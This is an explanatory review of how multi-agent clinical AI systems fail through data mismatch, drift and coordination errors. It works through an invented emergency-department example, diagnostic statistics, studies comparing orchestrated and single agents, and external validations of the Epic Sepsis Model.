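# Drift, data mismatch and coordination errors in multi-agent clinical AI

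## What a multi-agent clinical system is and how it can fail

A multi-agent clinical system consists of two or more AI components that share one clinical workflow, such as assessing a patient in an emergency department or checking a prescription before a pharmacist releases it. Each component, or agent, has its own task, reads inputs, and produces outputs or actions that others use. Most recent interest is in agents built on large language models, which can read a clinical note, query a database and write a recommendation. A predictive model that turns a patient's record into a risk score also counts as an agent here if a person or another system acts on the score.

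*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review of 557 studies, found that researchers use the word "agent" for anything from a program that makes a single call to an outside tool to a team that coordinates over a long workflow. The review reserves "multi-agent system" for agents with specialised roles that communicate. Two risk models that run on the same ward without exchanging messages would not qualify. A wider definition that includes them is more useful to someone responsible for safety, because the two models can still interfere with each other.

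The orchestrator is the component that assigns tasks to agents and collects their results. It may be a language model or an ordinary program with a fixed order of steps. A handoff occurs when one agent passes information or responsibility to the next.

### Chains, panels and co-deployed models

In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output. Rx Strategist, one of the systems that Fan and colleagues describe, checks prescriptions this way, in stages that draw on a database of linked medical facts and another of active ingredients. A later agent receives only the patient information that the designer lets through, so an early mistake can reach the end of the chain without being checked against anything that contradicts it.

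In a panel, several agents consider the same case and merge their opinions into one answer. MedAgents, for example, gives language-model agents the roles of different medical experts and has them discuss a case over several rounds. A panel can reach false consensus, which is agreement without independent checking. Agreement in a case conference is reassuring because the doctors have examined the evidence separately, but agents that share an underlying model and read the same summary may not have done so.

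Co-deployed models are separate predictive models that run on the same patients and affect one another only through the patients' care and medical records. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alert for life-threatening infection, is a real example. *AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) describes its behaviour in 24 hospitals. Suppose one of those hospitals also runs a model that predicts kidney injury. The sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give fluids and antibiotics, the treatment changes the patient's blood results, and the kidney model uses the changed results as input the next morning. Because nobody designed this connection between the two models, it may not appear on any diagram.

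Real systems mix these forms. A chain can use a panel for its diagnostic step, and the whole chain can run alongside a sepsis model that another department bought years earlier.

### An invented emergency department

The workflow below, including its patients and numbers, is invented. It has five agents and an orchestrator, an ordinary program that calls the agents and forwards their outputs.

- The intake agent reads the triage nurse's entries and writes a structured history.
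- The laboratory agent reads blood results and writes warnings about abnormal ones.
- The medication agent reads the history and the laboratory warnings, and proposes drugs and doses.
- The diagnosis agent ranks the likely diagnoses.
- The summary agent writes the page that the emergency doctor reads before accepting or rejecting the proposals.

The example involves creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A high blood level suggests that the kidneys are working poorly, and doctors then avoid ketorolac, a painkiller that can damage them further. In each of the following cases, the medication agent proposes ketorolac for a patient who should not have it.

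**Data mismatch** is a difference, present when a system is deployed, between the data it receives and the data it was trained or tested on. The laboratory agent warns when creatinine exceeds 110 micromoles per litre, the unit used in the records its developers tested it on. The emergency department's bedside analyser reports milligrams per decilitre, and the software that connects it to the record drops the unit. A man with no known kidney disease has a creatinine of 203 micromoles per litre, which reaches the agent as 2.3 because one milligram per decilitre equals 88.4 micromoles per litre. The agent compares 2.3 with 110 and writes no warning.

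The reverse mistake would have been much less dangerous, because the direction of the error determines whether it triggers an alarm. An agent that expected milligrams and received 203 would have raised an alarm for that patient and for almost everyone else, and someone would have reported the problem within hours.

**Drift** is a change after deployment in the data, in clinical practice or in the model itself that alters how the system performs. Six months after launch, the agents are unchanged, but the hospital introduces a new triage template. Nurses used to type past illnesses on a free line, and the new screen offers tick boxes that do not include kidney disease. When an illness is not recorded, the intake agent assumes the patient does not have it. A woman with long-standing kidney disease arrives in severe pain, and the medication agent has to propose a painkiller before her blood results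 are back. It finds nothing in her history to rule out ketorolac, which can further damage her kidneys.

Sometimes the agent itself changes. Fan and colleagues point out that suppliers may alter proprietary models without notice. Xu and colleagues extend the idea of drift to behaviour. For example, an agent may become less consistent about its verification steps across repeated runs, which an auditor cannot detect from a single run.

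**A coordination error** occurs when agents lose, distort or wrongly endorse the information they pass to one another. This time the man's creatinine arrives as 203 with the right unit, and the laboratory agent writes a correct warning about his kidneys. The orchestrator forwards written comments only to the diagnosis agent. The medication agent relies on comments for its kidney check, so when it receives none, it assumes there is no kidney problem. Each agent would pass if tested alone on the input it received.

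### Why the failures look alike from outside

In all three cases, the emergency doctor sees the same page, with a fluent summary, a proposal for ketorolac and no mention of kidneys. Distinguishing the cases requires a trace, the stored record of every input, message, tool call and output in one run. In the unit case, the laboratory agent's input contains 2.3 without a unit, and its output contains no warning. After the template change, the history is blank where earlier histories had text. In the coordination case, the warning appears in the laboratory agent's output but not in the medication agent's input.

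The labels also overlap more than the definitions suggest. If the hospital had bought the bedside analyser in month six, the same unit fault would count as drift, and no test before launch would have caught it. Or suppose a supplier updates the laboratory agent's language model, and it starts writing "renal impairment" instead of "kidney warning". If the orchestrator finds warnings by searching for the old phrase, it will miss the new one, and drift inside one agent will show up as a lost message between two.

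A team that wrongly blames the handoff may spend weeks redesigning the message format while the analyser keeps sending numbers without units.

### Measuring a model on ten patients

Some failures show up only across many patients, so a hospital needs statistics to detect them. Suppose the invented department adds a model that predicts each patient's risk of kidney injury in the next two days and flags those with a risk of 50% or more. Ten patients pass through the department.

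| Patient | Predicted risk | Flag | Kidney injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | yes |
| B | 80% | yes | yes |
| C | 70% | yes | no |
| D | 60% | yes | yes |
| E | 50% | yes | no |
| F | 20% | no | yes |
| G | 10% | no | no |
| H | 10% | no | no |
| I | 5% | no | no |
| J | 5% | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. Four patients had kidney injury and the model flagged three of them, so sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, which is four of six, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, which is three of five, or 60%.

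The last figure depends heavily on how common the outcome is. Suppose the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 4% of patients develop kidney injury instead of 40%. Among 1,000 patients, it catches 30 of 40 cases and raises 320 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in eleven is correct. This is one reason Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that high accuracy on old records does not establish diagnostic usefulness, which also depends on the population, the threshold and the harm each kind of error does.

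Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not, regardless of the threshold. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Random scores would average 0.5. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the model orders 21 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.875.

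Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. The ten predictions add up to 4.0 expected cases, and four occurred, which looks perfect. Split the table in half, though, and small gaps appear: the top five patients have an average predicted risk of 70% against an observed 60%, and the bottom five have 10% against 20%. Expected calibration error is the average of such gaps, weighted by the size of each group. It is 0.1 with two groups and zero if all ten patients form one group, which illustrates Fan and colleagues' warning that the measure is sensitive to how one draws the groups. (Ten patients are far too few to judge calibration anyway.)

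A model can lose calibration without losing any discrimination. Halving every predicted risk in the table would leave the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC would still be 0.875, but the highest prediction would fall to 45% and the model would flag nobody. A monitoring dashboard that showed only the AUROC would not reveal that the alarm had stopped working.

These measures suit a component that outputs a risk, but they are little help in detecting whether the summary agent left out a warning or the orchestrator sent it to the wrong place. To find those errors, an evaluator has to look at the steps.

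### Two ways for the data to move

A model reads inputs *x* about a patient to predict the outcome *y*. The joint distribution is the product P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x), and either factor can change. P(x) describes which patients arrive, and P(y|x) gives the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays fixed. For example, a nursing home opens nearby and the department sees more patients over 80, but an 80-year-old with given blood results is as likely to develop kidney injury as before. The model may still perform worse if its training data included few such patients.

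Concept drift is a change in P(y|x) over time. For example, if the hospital adopts a better fluid protocol and patients with the same inputs develop kidney injury less often, the model's predictions will be too high even if the mix of patients has not changed. A sepsis alert deployed alongside the kidney model could have the same effect on it by prompting earlier treatment.

The new triage template changes both P(x) and P(y|x) in the data the model receives, so it does not fit neatly under either name. Suppose that before the change, 20 of every 100 patients had kidney disease recorded in their history, and 8 of them developed kidney injury. The other 80 had a blank entry, and 4 of them developed kidney injury, so a blank meant a 5% risk. After the change, all 100 entries are blank and 12 of those patients develop kidney injury, so a blank means a 12% risk, although no patient is sicker than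 before.

A hospital can observe a change in inputs sooner than a change in P(y|x). Xu and colleagues report that alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model rose by 43% across 24 hospitals within three weeks of the first COVID-19 case, while the number of inpatients fell by 35%. A fixed model computes its score from *x* alone, so such a jump is good evidence that the inputs changed, but it doesn't show whether P(y|x) also changed. Checking that requires outcomes, which are available only after a label delay, the time between a prediction and the recording of the outcome that shows whether it was right.

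### What kinds of evidence exist

Fan and colleagues sort studies into five levels by how close they come to ordinary care, and most studies fall well below the highest level. The first level is static benchmarks, typically sets of examination questions. The second is interactive benchmarks, in which agents work in a simulated clinic or a virtual record system. The third is tests on retrospective records from real patients. The fourth is external evaluation, which covers data from other institutions and independent expert assessment. The fifth is prospective work in an operating hospital, which includes clinical trials and silent deployment, where a system runs on live cases without influencing care.

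Other reviews also found little clinical evidence. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites several. One review of 20 studies of clinical agents found no prospective multicentre trial. Another found seven qualifying studies, one of which had reached real patients. A third classed more than 60% of 32 multi-agent studies as proof of concept. Xu and colleagues, whose search ended in October 2025, list 29 agents and grade the evidence for each. Twenty have no peer-reviewed evaluation, nine have only early tests, and none reaches the grade for prospective clinical impact.

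A separate problem is that researchers rarely measure what would reveal a fault like the halved risks above. Fan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, in which 5% used data from real patient care and 1.2% assessed calibration and uncertainty.

### How far these systems are in routine use

As of October 2026, the agents that hospitals run at scale seem to be mostly administrative. In *Health systems scale AI agents*, a trade-press survey of American health system executives by Becker's Hospital Review, Intermountain Health describes agents that sort IT tickets and reschedule appointments. Mass General Brigham's chief information officer said the health system had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth was using agents to follow up with discharged patients and prepare others for surgery, but was not yet extending them to other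 departments.

Some exceptions do narrow clinical jobs. Becker's Hospital Review's *Which AI companies health systems are betting on* (2026) reports that Hackensack Meridian Health has launched one agent that looks up policies for neonatal nurses and another that analyses trends in laboratory values and generates recommendations for preventive care. The second is fairly similar to the invented laboratory agent. The article does not describe the two agents handing work to each other, and a hospital can have several agents without having a chain or a panel.

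Fan and colleagues classify China's Agent Hospital as a simulated hospital. *Majdnem teljesen elvette az emberi orvosok munkáját a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Origo, instead presents it as a working institution with 14 AI doctors and four AI nurses that can handle 3,000 patients a day. The report's account of real care is more modest, with AI supporting intake, risk prediction and diagnosis at a hospital in Beijing. It is weak evidence that AI does more than this, such as treating patients by itself.

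Ardic (2026), a general review of clinical agents, likewise finds relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. So chains and panels of language-model agents are probably still rare in everyday diagnosis and treatment, though a search of published sources can easily miss a local pilot. Co-deployed predictive models, the third arrangement, are probably more common. Ordinary hospitals were running sepsis alerts by 2020, and any that have since added a second risk model for the same patients already have this arrangement, even if their staff don't think of it as a multi-agent system.

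## Deciding whether to divide the work among agents

The simplest alternative to a multi-agent system is a single language model that receives the whole case, calls the tools it needs and writes the answer. A team that wants several agents should first test how well one performs. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, 45% of clinical multi-agent studies use a sequential pipeline, 36% a supervisor that delegates tasks and merges the results, and 9% a vote. These shares reflect only what researchers chose to build, so they don't help much in deciding whether one agent is enough.

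The decision also depends on what the team wants to divide. There is fairly good experimental evidence for splitting a queue of unrelated tasks, but the evidence for splitting the work on one patient is mixed and comes mostly from benchmarks.

### Splitting a queue of unrelated tasks

The strongest clinical result in favour of several agents comes from Mount Sinai, a New York health system. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave four language models batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 tasks. The tasks were finding cancer abstracts in an index of 234,650 PubMed records, extracting fields from discharge notes, and calculating drug doses.

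In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker and merged the replies. Each worker had one tool and saw only its own task. A program marked an answer correct only if it matched the stored answer, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The table shows the smallest and largest batches. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write, and their number is a rough measure of the computing used.

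| | 5 tasks, orchestrated | 5 tasks, single agent | 80 tasks, orchestrated | 80 tasks, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, four models pooled | 90.6% | 73.1% | 65.3% | 16.6% |
| Tokens, GPT-4.1-mini only | 3,700 | 25,000 | 60,000 | 3.9 million |

The gap in accuracy between orchestrated agents and a single agent opened once batches grew past ten tasks. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, stayed between 91.4% and 96% at every batch size when orchestrated, but fell from 96% to 33.9% as a single agent.

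The widely quoted saving of "up to 65 times" is 3.9 million tokens divided by 60,000, both figures from one model at the highest load. At five tasks, the ratio was about seven. The single agent's total probably grew so fast because each new turn sends the accumulated conversation through the model again. Two of the other models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B, often returned no usable output on large single-agent batches, which makes their token counts hard to compare.

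Orchestration was slower at light load. With GPT-4.1-mini, the single agent finished five tasks in a third of the time that the orchestrated system needed, but took 2.7 times as long for 80. (The ratios are safer than the times themselves, which the paper gives in seconds and which would mean that 80 orchestrated tasks took 36 hours.)

Mount Sinai's press release for the study, *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, claims that the multi-agent approach "kept performance steady". That is a fair description of GPT-4.1-mini, but pooled accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, and about a third of the orchestrated answers were wrong at 80 tasks.

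The study also did not test the simplest remedy, giving one agent the tasks one at a time. A loop that calls the same model with a fresh context for each task would keep unrelated material out of the prompt just as well. At five tasks GPT-4.1-mini scored 96% in both arrangements, so the model could clearly do the work when the prompt was short. The results are therefore better evidence for short prompts than for teams of specialised agents, though giving each worker only one tool may also have helped.

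The study leaves other questions open because its workload was simulated. The tasks were unrelated, so no worker depended on another's result, and a warning could not get lost between workers as it did in the invented emergency department. Every task had one known answer, whereas a doctor's question often has several defensible ones. Real requests also arrive irregularly and differ in urgency, and nobody in the study had to read the answers and act on them. Klang and colleagues accept most of these limitations. They describe the tasks as building blocks of clinical work and ask for validation on real notes, with clinicians reviewing the output. Mount Sinai plans to test the systems on real-time patient data next.

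### Splitting the work on one patient

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared multi-agent systems with single language models and older specialised methods on four kinds of medical task. On written examination questions, the multi-agent systems did not consistently beat a good single model. The top score on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination, was 89.9%, achieved by sampling one model's reasoning several times and keeping the most common answer. The older specialised methods generally did best at answering questions about medical images and at predicting death or readmission from structured records.

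Multi-agent systems did complete more of each task in the benchmark's "clinical workflow automation" tasks. That name is a little misleading, because the tasks were 100 data-analysis questions about hospital datasets, such as extracting variables, fitting a model or drawing a chart. The result therefore applies more to hospital data analysis than to care on the wards.

Other clinical comparisons have also found limited benefit. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, cites a benchmark of generalist clinical agents in which accuracy gains of 0.5–8.9% were not statistically significant. The agents used 10 to 100 times as many tokens and took two to three times as long.

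Sometimes the content of the prompts matters more than the number of agents. In *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, researchers asked language models to find red flags, or signs of a dangerous cause, in written headache cases. An orchestrated system with clinical guidelines in its prompts scored highest with every model. When the researchers replaced the guidelines with plain questions, the orchestrated system reliably beat a single model with guidelines only when using the largest model. Orchestration with guidelines helped small and medium-sized models most, which may interest hospitals that have to run models on their own hardware.

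#### Comparisons at equal cost

A multi-agent system often makes more calls, retrieves more documents and writes longer transcripts than the single model it is compared with. If it performs better, the extra information may be the reason. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) raise this objection in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* and try to address it by keeping the model, tools, prompt template and output limit per call the same across five arrangements. They tested these on 100 prediction-market questions, with no web search. No difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the study mostly demonstrates the method.

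*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison. It tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement with matched token budgets. Its tasks were also non-clinical, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Independent agents worked alone, and a final component only joined their outputs. Centralised agents reported to an orchestrator that checked and merged their work, decentralised agents debated with one another, and hybrid systems combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

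| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification in traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

On average, using several agents lowered performance by 0.3% relative to a single agent, but the effect varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a centralised team outperformed the single agent by 80.8%, because one agent could read regulatory news while others went through company filings and assessed operations. In the Minecraft tasks, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. Making an object there takes a few steps in a fixed order, and the team used its budget on messages about a recipe that any one agent could have looked up.

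For the amplification values in the last column of the table, Kim and colleagues used the text of the traces to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The value of 17.2 for independent agents does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. They failed 63.0% of the tasks and the single agent failed 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Amplification also had no significant effect of its own in the regression that the researchers used to explain performance.

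*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a bound on how quickly failures can accumulate. If *n* agents handle separate subtasks and each fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is at most *n* times *p*. The teams in the main comparison had no more than four agents, so their bound is at most four times *p*, which suggests that 17.2 measures something other than this accumulation of failures.

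Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. A builder could use this threshold as a rough warning but not as a rule, because on one set of office tasks a single agent solved 62.9% and a decentralised team still did slightly better. The statistical evidence that the effect of team size depends on single-agent performance also weakens once the analysis accounts for all 260 combinations coming from only six task sets.

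The breakdown by type of error is more encouraging for clinical use. In 8.3% of cases with a central orchestrator, agents failed to use information established earlier, compared with 15.8–25.2% at baseline. Numerical errors, including unit-conversion mistakes, fell from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. However, adding channels between agents can increase errors. In the hybrid systems, numerical errors rose to 26.4%, and 12.4% of cases had a coordination failure such as a misread message, compared with 1.8% under central control alone.

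The models in this comparison are no longer the newest. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration*, a July 2026 study, tested GPT-4o and the more recent GPT-5.5 on simulated decisions for a Mars rover. It again found that a single agent needed less computing than multiple agents, which suggests that better models have not eliminated the overhead, at least on simple decisions.

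### Google's personal health agent

*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in October, reports a clearer advantage for using several agents. The system it describes answers people's questions about their fitness-tracker data, blood tests and habits. It has an orchestrator and three specialists: a data science agent, a domain expert agent and a health coach agent, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 models.

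The study made two comparisons that are easy to confuse in press coverage. One was between each specialist agent and the base Gemini model. The data science agent's code passed 75.5% of tests at the first attempt, against 58.4% for the base model. The domain expert agent scored only slightly higher than the base model on health examination questions, 83.6% against 81.8%, but clinicians rated 65% of its summaries of patient data useful or very useful, against 30% of the base model's.

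They then compared the complete system with an earlier single-agent system, PHIA, and with the same three specialists answering in parallel. Of 45 users, 46.7% ranked the orchestrated system first overall, 28.9% the parallel one and 24.4% PHIA. Three health experts gave the systems average quality ratings of 72.8%, 64.3% and 54.4%, in the same order. The comparison with the parallel system is more informative because the two had the same specialists and differed mainly in whether an orchestrator coordinated them. PHIA differed in other ways too.

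The orchestrated system used more model calls and time than PHIA, averaging 6.5 calls and 205 seconds per response compared with 3.0 calls and 36 seconds. The orchestrated system is also a prototype for consumer wellness, and the researchers explicitly exclude diagnosis and triage.

Diaz (2026), in *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps*, a trade-press article, reported "safety gaps in 17% of summaries". The figure is correct but narrower than the headline suggests, because it covers only health summaries that the domain expert agent wrote alone. It is not a failure rate for the orchestrated system and can't show whether dividing the work made the advice safer or more dangerous. Experts judged that 83% of the summaries had no or minimal potential for harm, 15% could cause mild harm and 2% could cause moderate to severe harm. That 2% would still be a serious problem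 in a hospital, where a later agent might take such a summary as its input.

### The arithmetic of a chain

None of these studies measured how errors build up along a clinical chain. *Beyond Single Systems* (Salehi, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the ethics of multi-agent radiology, gives the usual calculation. If five agents work in sequence and each is right 95% of the time, the chain is right 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent, that any one of them makes the final result wrong, and that nothing corrects them.

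Suppose a final checker catches and repairs 60% of the wrong results. The chain is wrong 22.6% of the time and the checker misses 40% of those cases, so 9.0% of the final results are wrong and 91.0% are right. If the checker cannot detect half of the errors because it uses the same model or inputs as the chain, it catches 60% of the other half, or 30% of all errors, and 84.2% of the final results are right.

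In general, for *n* steps that are each right with probability *p*, a checker with detection rate *d*, and a share *b* of errors that the checker cannot see:

P(correct) = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)(1 − d(1 − b))

| Five steps at 95% each | Correct results |
|---|---|
| No checker | 77.4% |
| Checker repairs 60% of errors | 91.0% |
| The same checker, blind to half of the errors | 84.2% |
| Checker repairs 60% of errors but spoils 5% of correct results | 87.1% |
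| Checker repairs 22.7% of errors | 82.5% |

The last row uses a measured value. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, systems whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. This is not quite the detection rate of a final checker, but 60% looks optimistic by comparison. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports a larger improvement, from invented findings or facts in 8–15% of single agents' outputs to close to zero when cross-checking between agents was combined with document retrieval. Those tests used synthetic or curated cases, and because both changes were made together, it is hard to know how much the checking contributed.

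#### Where the assumptions fail

The 95% figure for each step is probably too high. Developers usually measure accuracy by giving each agent clean, correct input, but hospital data are messier. The figure also excludes losses in the handoffs between agents. At 90% per step, the five-step chain without a checker would be right only 59.0% of the time.

The 77.4% figure is too pessimistic in two respects. First, errors are not independent, because some patients are difficult for every agent. In the extreme case, all five agents fail on the same 5% of patients and the chain is right 95% of the time. Second, many errors are harmless. If the intake agent records the wrong arrival time, the choice of painkiller may not change, yet the calculation counts the case as a failure.

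Errors also spread between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the instructions of a system's first agent and counted how many agents took it up. In chain workflows, the number rose one step at a time. This spread doesn't lower the 77.4%, because a case with one mistake is already counted as lost. But it makes the error harder for the checker to catch, because by the end of the chain several outputs agree with the error and there may be no contradiction left to notice.

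The errors the checker can't detect are likely to matter most. In the invented department's unit error, a checker that reads the same unitless creatinine value would approve the missing warning, however well it reasons. A checker with access to the analyser's original message would see the unit. A second agent with the same inputs is therefore much less useful than you would expect from its test score. Votes among panel members have a similar weakness, which a later section explains.

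The chain's 77.4% should be compared with a single model's accuracy on the whole job, not with one agent's 95%, since a single model must get through the same five steps. If the single model's accuracy were 85%, the chain would beat it only with the better checker, and would fall just short with the half-blind one. The single model could also have a checker, and one that repaired 60% of its errors would raise its accuracy from 85% to 94%.

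### Choosing an arrangement

Separate agents work best for tasks that each can finish without knowing what the others are finding. In the invented department, one agent can read the triage notes while another reads the blood results. Choosing a painkiller depends on both, and it went wrong when the medication agent saw only part of the record. A component that receives the full history and the original laboratory values should make that decision, even if the design becomes less tidy.

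Dependent steps are a reason to use an agent, but not several. One agent can adapt to an intermediate result, and the Minecraft experiments suggest that it will often do so better than a team. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* seems to give the opposite advice, because it considers an agentic design most defensible when the evidence comes from sources that a single validated model cannot take in together, when the next step depends on an intermediate result, and when a person can inspect the evidence behind the output. But the review is mainly about whether to use adaptive agents instead of a fixed model. For a risk score from structured records, the evidence from MedAgentBoard favours a conventional predictive model over both one agent and several.

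A heavy workload is a good reason to divide work among agents if the tasks are unrelated and would otherwise share a prompt. A loop that handles one task at a time is the obvious first attempt. Specialised workers make more sense when the tasks need different tools or instructions, or must run at the same time. For a clinic that sends five requests an hour, an orchestrator may add delay without any benefit.

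If a builder divides a case among agents, the best places to divide it are where something outside the language model can check the output. A program can test whether a laboratory value has a unit, whether a dose is within the permitted range for the patient's weight, or whether code runs. Kim and colleagues found the largest error reduction, 31.4%, in financial analysis, where outputs were structured numbers. There is no comparable test for a ranked list of diagnoses, so passing one to another agent adds a handoff but little protection against errors.

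How much a delay matters depends on the clinical setting. An extra three minutes, roughly the difference between Google's orchestrated system and PHIA, would hardly matter in an overnight medication review, but it could make the same design useless in a resuscitation room, where staff would act before the answer arrived.

These criteria can narrow the choice, but a hospital still has to test the remaining arrangements on its own cases, giving each the same information and a similar amount of computing. This requires more cases than a typical demonstration uses. To distinguish 85% accuracy from 91% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the hospital would need roughly 450 cases per arrangement, or fewer if both arrangements process the same patients.

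## Checking that the data match before deployment

A test on a hospital's own cases is informative only if the cases reach the system in the same form as they will after launch. If an analyst has already converted the units and filled in late results, the test can miss faults in the live feed. The checks below begin with the patients, because a model can do worse in a new population even when every value arrives correctly. The checks need only local records and the model's outputs, so a hospital can also run them on a product it cannot inspect internally.

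### Population and prevalence

As the kidney-injury example showed, positive predictive value falls when prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, falls. Suppose a sepsis model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
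| Positive predictive value | 47% | 14% |

Suppose a downstream agent reads these alerts and proposes antibiotics when the chance of sepsis exceeds 50%. Its developers worked at the hospital with 10% prevalence, so it treats every alert as a 47% chance of sepsis. It then finds a laboratory result that is three times as common in patients with sepsis as in those without. At 10% prevalence, the odds go from 80:90 to 240:90, which is a 73% chance of sepsis. At 2% prevalence, they go from 16:98 to 48:98, which is 33%. (This assumes that the alert and the laboratory result are independent among patients with sepsis, and also among those without.) The agent calculates 73% at both hospitals, so at the second it proposes antibiotics for a group in which two-thirds of the patients don't have sepsis.

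The same thing can happen within one hospital. If the two groups are an intensive care unit and a general ward, their combined positive predictive value is 96 out of 284 alerts, or 34%. An agent that uses this combined value for both units will overestimate how often the ward's alerts are correct and underestimate how often the intensive care unit's are.

It is safer to pass on a locally calibrated risk than the word "alert". If prevalence changes from π to π′ but patients with and without the condition otherwise look the same as before, the correction is:

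new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

This lowers the 47% to 14%. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they often don't, because a hospital with less sepsis may also have milder cases that are harder to detect. A hospital should therefore measure both itself.

Before deployment, a hospital can run the model silently on consecutive patients from each unit that will use it and compare the results with outcomes as the hospital defines them. The number of cases matters more than the number of patients. With 40 sepsis cases, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. At 2% prevalence, it takes about 2,000 patients to find 40 cases.

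### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the company built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

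*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system, who had 38,455 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. A 2026 review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, gives the model's sensitivity in that study as 33% and its positive predictive value as 12%. These figures imply that the model raised an alert in nearly one in five hospitalizations and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

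Part of the gap between Epic's results and the University of Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team used a clinical definition. Billing codes are meant for payment and are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. A hospital that checks only the inputs would miss this mismatch, because it is in how the outcome is defined.

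In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would reduce false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses. That is true, but the model was already missing most sepsis cases, and a higher threshold cannot make it detect more.

Michigan may also have been an unusually hard place for the model. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, where the model did worse if sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations, so a single published figure was a weak guide to how it would perform at another hospital.

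#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis prediction model that each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organizations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these counts in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. The new model's AUROC was 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the old one. To compare sites, they found the score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each.

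| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The table also shows that prevalence alone does not predict how often alerts are correct. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis prevalence, but its alerts were correct more often than Michigan's because the model's specificity was much higher at MetroHealth.

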